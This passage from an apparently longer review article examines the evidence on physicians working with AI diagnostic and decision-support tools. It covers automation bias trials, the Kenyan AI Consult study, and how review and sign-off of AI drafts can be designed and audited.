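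But c and o can change. A physician who becomes more suspicious of AI in general will probably raise both, and one with automation bias will have low values of both. A physician who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged and adds to the cost. The ratio improves when the physician has information about whether this particular answer is wrong. For example, an anesthesiologist who can see heavy bleeding has good grounds to reject the software's conclusion that propofol caused a fall in blood pressure.

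A hospital can also improve the result by choosing which cases the physician reviews. Suppose the software marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, and 70 of its 100 errors are among them. The physician in the first example, who corrects 40 percent of errors and overturns 5 percent of right answers, would correct 28 of the marked errors and overturn 6 or 7 of the marked right answers. Accuracy would rise by about 2 points instead of falling by half a point. This works only if the software can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

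Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a physician corrects 40 of those but changes 198 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls by about 1.6 points. If the 40 corrections are heart attacks that the AI missed and the 198 mistakes are unnecessary blood tests, the patients are still better off.

The formula also assumes there is a right answer, so it fits diagnosis better than management reasoning. If a physician overrides the software because of what the patient wants, a study that scores answers against a guideline could count that as a mistake.

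### Physicians and LLMs on written cases

Researchers have tested physicians and AI on written cases, on hospital records and in live care. These settings answer different parts of the question.

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases, or vignettes | How well people and AI reason from the same facts | Finding the facts, because a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen what to include |
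| Real or simulated hospital records | Whether the reasoning survives incomplete, untidy information and, in a simulation, which tests the AI would order | What the patient looks and sounds like, and what would have happened if someone had acted on the AI's answer |
| Live care | Whether clinicians use the advice and whether patients do better | Small benefits and rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

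The result that most troubles supporters of hybrid care comes from an early trial with written cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). In late 2023, the researchers randomly gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been made public. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer.

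Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an estimated difference of 2 points with a plausible range of −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same diagnostic cases.

The trial did not measure whether the physicians overruled better advice. They could ask a chatbot whatever they liked, rather than review a finished answer, and 29 of the 50 had never used one or used one less than once a month. The researchers had refined the prompt that GPT-4 received when it worked alone. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the proposed explanations, including poor prompting and dismissal of correct suggestions, remain untested. The result therefore gives no estimate of c or o.

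The same group later tested management reasoning, or deciding what to do next, and got a different result. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarizes the trial, in which 92 physicians worked through five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their median score was 41 percent, almost the same as the 42 percent GPT-4 scored alone.

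Newer models then outscored both groups. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, gave the same five management cases to o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and it scored 89 percent. On 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78 percent of the time. However, it did not name significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could be fatal if overlooked, than physicians did.

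The researchers did not test physicians working with o1-preview, a model from 2024. Their results show that it could outscore physicians who had an older model, but not that physicians working with it would have lowered its score.

### Emergency patients and simulated records

The most informative part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two experienced physicians each gave a second opinion at three points in the visit, using only the text in the record at that time. Two other physicians scored the answers and could hardly ever tell which came from AI. This table gives the percentage of patients for whom o1 and each of the first two physicians gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

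| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The model's lead over the physicians was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. It led the better physician by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. With only two physicians in the comparison, the size of the gap depends heavily on who they were. The scorers gave the same rating only 54 percent of the time.

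These records had not been tidied the way written cases are. Adam Rodman, a senior author, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the big conclusion for him was that the model worked with "messy real-world data". But somebody had already questioned the patients and recorded what they found. The model could not hear how breathless a patient was or look at a scan. The researchers also note that emergency physicians often have more urgent questions than the exact diagnosis, such as who needs treatment immediately and who can go home. Thomas Buckley, another author, said in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* that AI is "still very far" from reproducing everything in a physician's reasoning, and called for clinical trials.

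When an AI gives a second opinion on a finished record, other people have already gathered the information. A German team led by Jakob Kather had the software do more of that work. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that evaluates information, orders tests and prepares decisions in a simulated hospital record system. According to Nature Asia, MIRA questions a second AI that plays the patient and answers in line with the histories in real clinical notes. MIRA can choose from more than 85,000 options, and the team evaluated it on over 500 real emergency cases.

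Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8 percent across 311 cases, compared with 78.1 percent for physicians. This is a harder test than a vignette because the AI must decide what to ask and what to order, which creates more ways to go wrong than reading a prepared summary. But the test still replays past care. A real patient may leave out an important symptom or get worse while waiting for a test, and an old record contains results only for tests that someone ordered at the time. The comparison also does not show whether a physician who reviewed MIRA's plans would make them better or worse, because it tests MIRA against physicians.

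The same issue of evidence arises with AMIE, which Google's researchers tested on care over several visits. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that AMIE did about as well as, and sometimes better than, 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios, on measures such as treatment accuracy and choice of tests. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol considers both systems to have moved well beyond helping with diagnosis, because they produce complete care plans. That weakens any claim that AI can diagnose diseases but not manage them.

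### What pooled studies of teams show

Many teams of a clinician and AI software do better than the clinician alone but no better than the software alone. Outperforming the clinician justifies giving the clinician the software, and outperforming the software as well justifies keeping the clinician.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields, at least 20 of them medical. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams gained when the people alone were better than the AI and lost when the AI alone was better, the pattern Emanuel and colleagues rely on. But the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have involved the kind of LLMs physicians now use.

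The experiments may also have given people too little chance to improve. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reanalyzed the studies and argue that the pessimistic result reflects designs that paid little attention to human learning. A participant who sees a system for an hour without being told which answers were wrong has little opportunity to improve, but a physician who sees hundreds of the same system's answers and finds out which were wrong may learn to correct more of its errors and wrongly override fewer of its correct answers.

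Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 health care studies. According to Hindustan Times, AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points, but most teams did not outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Medical Economics quotes the analysis's conclusion that the teams did not outperform AI alone. If teams are about as accurate as the AI by itself, the clinicians' corrections and mistaken overrides roughly cancel out. But an average difference near zero can include tasks where review clearly helps and others where it clearly hurts. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that the teams in Liu's analysis did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other.

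Evidence on LLMs in particular is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone in studies that compared the two, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. A broader review of 140 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that most reported benefits from human-AI collaboration, but the studies usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

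The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from groups rather than from a single physician using AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed written cases most reliably, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. When a group pools its answers, no single member can overturn a right one. This supports combining independent opinions on hard cases, but most hospitals could not assemble such a group for every patient.

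### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest test in live care reversed the usual roles, with the AI checking the clinician's work. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to consult. Penda built a checker called AI Consult into its electronic record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

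1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on to the next.
2. The system sends what the clinician has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines.
3. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

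After a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or keep it. Penda needed some trial and error to time the check. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a trial between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients whom these officers treated. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family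 physicians judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

AI Consult improved what the officers wrote. In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes were about 70 percent higher with the tool. But treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group.

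The raw failure rate was slightly lower without AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics, which may explain the reversal. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result is still compatible with no effect, since the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

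Ranji is right that the process improved without a demonstrable gain for patients, but the trial does not show that AI Consult made no difference to them. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent. Their best estimate was half that reduction, or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. On the trial's assumptions, a study would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect an effect that small reliably. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, adds in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

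Some of the improvement in the notes may also be GPT-4o's wording rather than a change in the care patients received, because the officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record. The narrower measures support this suspicion. Officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics to similar shares of feverish patients, 76 percent with the tool and 79 percent without, and there was no clear difference in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that GPT-4o cost.

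Officers also often failed to act on good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 percent of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of the alerts, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 484 of those involved following some or all of the advice, since officers ignored it entirely in only 232 cases. Supporters of autonomous AI could take this as a sign that people waste good advice, but an AI acting alone would have had nobody to stop it when its advice was unsafe or inappropriate.

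The trial raised no safety concerns, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to the hospital, too few to rule out a rare harm. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less room for improvement than elsewhere. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

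Results from an earlier study of the same tool looked more favorable. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, after Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

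Penda had worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the tool would have raised on the records of colleagues without it. Managers then appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they ended a visit with a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. Unresolved alerts fell substantially. Clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of visits that triggered an initial red alert dropped from 45 to 35 percent. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it is a better guide to what happens when a hospital simply turns such a tool on.

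Even in the earlier study, patients' own reports differed little between the groups. About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. The error figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. If so many visits contained errors and so few patients failed to improve, most of the errors cannot have affected how patients felt a week later. Some could matter over months or years, as untreated high blood pressure does, but neither study followed patients that long.

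Neither study tested GPT-4o alone, and the clinicians were not physicians, so the studies cannot settle the dispute over the *JAMA* viewpoint. That would take a trial in live care comparing AI alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians with AI on the same kind of decision. Insulin adjustment would be a practical place to start, because the dose has a measurable target and a clinician could set safety limits for all three groups. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths in ordinary primary care could take more than 100,000 patients.

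## How AI advice is presented, reviewed and signed off

In the Kenyan clinics, the clinician wrote first and received the software's comments afterward. A hospital could instead show the AI's answer first, attach a confidence score or an explanation to it, or let the AI draft an order for a physician to approve. Researchers have tested several of these arrangements by giving physicians wrong advice and measuring how much worse they did.

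### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, which should have made them hard to mislead. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary references and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

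About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for those with error-free advice.

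The 14 points are an average over six cases, and the advice contained errors in only three of them. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of that loss is help that the other physicians missed. The trial assigned no group to work without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much worse wrong advice was than no advice.

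In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect in mammography. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

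Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong information misleads physicians whether it comes from AI or a person. A radiologist may go wrong because a senior colleague has confidently misread a scan, and nobody calls that automation bias. To settle the question, a trial would need to give one group wrong advice from AI, a second group the same advice, word for word, under a colleague's name, and a third group no advice. If the advice misleads the first two groups equally, the problem is wrong advice in general. Automation bias in the strict sense would be any extra harm the advice does when physicians think it comes from AI.

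Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Do as AI say*. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate under either label, which supports the objection. However, an LLM's fluent, assured prose might persuade physicians more than a colleague's short note does, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The label can also affect how physicians rate good advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it more highly when they believed it came from an AI.

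A missed cancer harms the patient just as much whether a colleague or software made the mistake. The source matters for prevention, because a colleague's error usually affects a few patients, while an error in widely used software can reach every physician who relies on it.

Trials with planted errors also use AI that is wrong more often than a good product would be. The advice was wrong in half the cases in Qazi's trial and in 30 percent of the later mammograms in Dratsch's. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with an AI whose errors were not planted. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists adopted its error in 12 of them, about a tenth of the AI's errors and 0.2 percent of all readings. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation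 bias in about 7 percent of cases. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that physicians followed wrong recommendations less often than right ones, and that experts were less likely than others to follow the wrong ones.

### Who gives an opinion first

Physicians who see the AI's diagnosis before forming their own may use it as the starting point for their reasoning, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing the AI's diagnosis before and after forming one. It involved 70 US physicians and used the same written cases and scoring as the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues. The software was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze each case independently. It then produced a table with its diagnoses beside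 the physician's, including their disagreements and a critique of each diagnosis.

One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The second group's first answers also served as the baseline for physicians without AI.

| Who answered | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75 |
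| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82 |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85 |
| AI alone | 87 |

The paper's abstract gives 90 percent for AI alone, which is probably the median (89.5 percent in the discussion), while the other figures are averages. The AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers, and its lead over the physicians with AI could be due to chance.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could also be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that also favors early advice, because suggestions improved accuracy when they came before physicians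 had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterward.

Both groups gained far more from GPT-4 than the physicians in Goh's trial, whose 2-point improvement was uncertain. Everett and colleagues may be right to credit the structured collaboration, but their physicians also knew the technology better. Only 8 percent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in Goh's trial. The second-opinion group could also reconsider its answers, which might have helped some physicians improve even without AI.

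The AI's advice sometimes made physicians' answers worse. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis, nearly always by one point on a four-point scale, and rose in 36 percent. The same may have happened among physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, but they had recorded no earlier answer to compare.

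Anchoring also affected the AI. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to finish its analysis before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. The figure was 3 percent when the researchers compared physicians' diagnoses with lists GPT-4 had produced without seeing any physician's answer. The AI's agreement may therefore reassure a physician even though it partly repeats the physician's own opinion.

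Hospitals could prevent this by sending the AI only the case and withholding the physician's answer until it has finished. The physician would still commit to an answer first, which protects independent judgment and leaves a record of it. Having the physician answer first takes longer, however. Cases averaged 688 seconds when the AI came second and 631 when it came first, and the gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded physicians who had departed from the instructions. That delay is acceptable for an oncologist planning treatment but not for an anesthesiologist treating a sudden fall in blood pressure.

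### Confidence signals and withheld predictions

Physicians would make better use of AI if they knew which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one way of telling them. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three LLMs from different families and shown with a red, yellow or green light.

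The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. They received the benchmark score and the rating for each case together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The case rating seems more promising, because the benchmark score is the same for every answer and gives physicians no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Testing with planted errors may have made the method look more accurate than it is. Three other LLMs can probably recognize a mistake that a researcher inserts into ChatGPT's answer. They may be worse at recognizing mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, since models trained on much the same medical text can make the same mistakes. The light would then be green, and the physician would have more reason to trust a wrong answer than with no light at all. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would show how often this happens.

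Software could also hide its doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who treated hospital patients in written cases. The patients were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and each cause had its own treatment. The AI gave a score for each cause. One group saw all the scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician. This table shows the results when the software's prediction was wrong or withheld.

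| Percentage of decisions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Needed treatment not given | 31 | 41 | 42 |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40 | 55 | 41 |

The first two columns supply the comparison that Qazi's trial lacked, between wrong advice and no advice, and show that wrong advice did more harm. Hiding the wrong prediction stopped clinicians from giving unneeded treatments, but they withheld needed ones as often as if they had seen it. They may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient did not have pneumonia, even though each of them had ticked a box acknowledging that it did not mean that. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may be worse than getting an unnecessary one.

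The 78 clinicians with prior experience of decision support recovered fully when the software hid its wrong predictions, while the other 181 recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. Experience with such tools may teach clinicians how to interpret a missing score. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

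Real software would be worse than the researchers at choosing which AI predictions to hide. They found the AI's errors using the true diagnoses, which a hospital would not know when the software had to decide. They also hid a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect filter.

### Explanations

In a 2023 randomized study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from an ordinary AI model and from one biased by design. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explanations, which are supposed to let physicians notice when an AI's answer rests on the wrong reason, did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

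University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of explanations that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on why someone is short of breath. A clinician who understood the highlighted image could have rejected the prediction on that ground alone, but few seem to have done so.

Maps of the image areas that influenced an AI's prediction may add little, even when the AI is sound. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a map raised it to 88.5 percent, a further increase that could be due to chance.

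Explanations in words had more effect in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, who gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

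The list performed badly because radiologists often followed its first diagnosis when it was wrong, doing so in 63 to 80 percent of such cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25 to 31 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. This casts some doubt on the common advice that AI should offer alternatives to keep a physician's mind open.

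Spitzer and colleagues also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find flaws in the AI's logic, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists accepted it 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when the reasoning was sound. Radiologists who were checking the logic should have accepted the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty. The step-by-step answers were also right more often (80 percent) than the single diagnosis (75 percent) or the first item on the list (65 percent). On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the list did about as well as the step-by-step reasoning, so some of the apparent benefit of the explanation may have come from better answers.

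An explanation is most useful when it points to something the physician can check, which a paragraph of plausible physiology does not do. If software attributes a fall in blood pressure to bleeding and cites a falling blood count, the anesthesiologist can check the count and look at the surgical field.

### Approving an AI's draft

The case for sign-off is clear in oncology, where a wrong chemotherapy order can kill. In *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), the oncologist Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology says that any high-stakes use of AI must go through the physician, including the final click that places an order. Blakely's reason is accountability, since the order carries the physician's name and the physician's license depends on it being right for that patient at that time.

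The final click makes responsibility clear, but it catches errors only if the physician has checked the order first. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, studied that check in detail using a version of Google's AMIE. The process had four steps:

1. AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat. It may not give a diagnosis or personal advice, and a second program screens each reply before the patient sees it.
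2. AMIE writes a note with the findings, a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician opens the note beside the full transcript of the chat and edits whatever needs changing.
4. The physician sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation instead.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same work as AMIE under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know who had taken the history. Independent physicians rated the overall quality favorably in 68 percent of AMIE's cases, compared with 35 percent for the early-career physicians and 43 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

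The physicians' review added little. They accepted AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The independent physicians also judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 26 scenarios. When people rather than AMIE had taken the history, edits improved the diagnosis more often, perhaps because there was more to correct.

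These results may understate what a reviewer can do. The reviewers had no special training and could not ask the patient questions. Many of their edits shortened AMIE's long notes, added a warning about when to seek urgent care, or removed invented details, and the ratings captured such changes poorly. Edits did improve the follow-up recommendations. All the study's authors except Rodman worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

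A reviewer has to look for symptoms that the AI missed. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note treated gallbladder inflammation as unlikely. The note made sense as written, and a physician could find the mistake only by going back to the transcript, which included the pain.

Google's researchers have since tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories in a primary care clinic while a person supervised in real time. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety, and AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians. Live supervision lets someone intervene before a patient comes to harm, but it occupies a person for the whole conversation. Reviewing the AI's work afterward was meant to avoid this.

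### How long a real review takes

In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, reviewing an AMIE case took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation by a physician in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, so a physician could review five cases an hour instead of seeing three patients. If a clinic expected fifteen reviews an hour, the physician would have four minutes for each, a third of the time the reviewers used.

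Physicians can review more drafts when the drafts are shorter, but the number is still small. Suppose a physician has one hour to approve draft notes of 300 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes 75 seconds. Checking it against the medication list, recent test results and what the patient said takes another two minutes. A full review takes 195 seconds, so the physician can complete 18 in the hour. If more drafts arrive, the physician can still read up to 48, but has time to check fewer of them.

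| Drafts per hour | Seconds for each | Read in full | Also checked against the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 200 | 18 | 18 |
| 30 | 120 | 30 | 11 |
| 40 | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| 48 | 75 | 48 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 48 | 0 |

At 40 drafts an hour, the physician reads every word and may feel conscientious. Suppose four of those drafts omit an allergy, an error that only the record can reveal. If the physician checks five random drafts against the record, the chance of catching each omission is one in eight, and on average three and a half of the four will get through. Approval therefore becomes nominal for this kind of error well before the physician stops reading every draft, which happens above 48 an hour. The table also leaves out the time needed to correct mistakes, so the real limits are lower.

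These times are illustrative, and a hospital can measure its own. It can then limit the number of drafts per physician, or have software show the relevant allergy or test result beside each claim in the draft. Cutting the checking time from two minutes to 45 seconds would raise full reviews from 18 to 30 an hour. A hospital could also stop requiring individual approval of low-risk drafts and have physicians spend the time on orders that could do serious harm.

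Haste makes mistakes more serious as well as more likely to be missed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. But pathologists under time pressure did move their answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

Screen design also affects whether a physician corrects an error after noticing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. Many ordering systems let a physician approve a suggestion with one click but require a reason, a new search and a second confirmation to change it. A hospital that wants physicians to correct errors should make corrections about as easy as approval.

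### What override and edit records can reveal

Hospitals can log every approval, edit and override, but a physician's override rate alone doesn't show how well they catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 orders and 50 are wrong. One physician rejects exactly those 50, while another rejects 50 at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5 percent. A third physician who rejects nothing may be careless, or the AI's orders that month may all have been correct.

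Counting edits is no better. The reviewers in Vedadi's study thought about 40 percent of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change, but their edits seldom improved a diagnosis. Rejecting wrong advice also doesn't guarantee finding the right answer. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70 percent of its wrong diagnoses, but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in the experiment. Many of them must therefore have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

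Records reveal some failures. If a physician approves a 300-word draft in three seconds, they have not read it. An approval after three minutes is harder to interpret, because the physician may have been on the telephone. A sudden rise in overrides for one drug or one group of patients can point to a fault in the software. In the operating room, an ignored alert is ambiguous, since the anesthesiologist may have judged it false or never noticed it.

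The reason for an override matters too. If the log has no field for the patient's wishes, an override that respects them looks like any other, and a developer who trains the next version on the log could teach the AI to treat such care as an error.

To judge how well its review process works, a hospital needs to know which drafts were wrong, including those everybody approved. It can have independent physicians examine a random sample of approved and rejected drafts, as the panel in Kenya did with red alerts. The sample has to be large. If 2 percent of approved drafts contain a serious error, an audit of 100 approved drafts will find two on average, but about one audit in seven will find none.

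A hospital could test review more directly by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, in practice drafts that cannot reach a patient. If it mixed 50 flawed drafts with several hundred sound ones, it would learn how many flawed drafts its physicians catch and how many sound ones they make worse. Those two rates determine whether review does any good. Physicians might be more alert if they knew they were being tested, so the drafts would have to arrive in the ordinary queue, with a block that stops them from taking effect even after approval.

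## Risk predictions and warnings in the operating room

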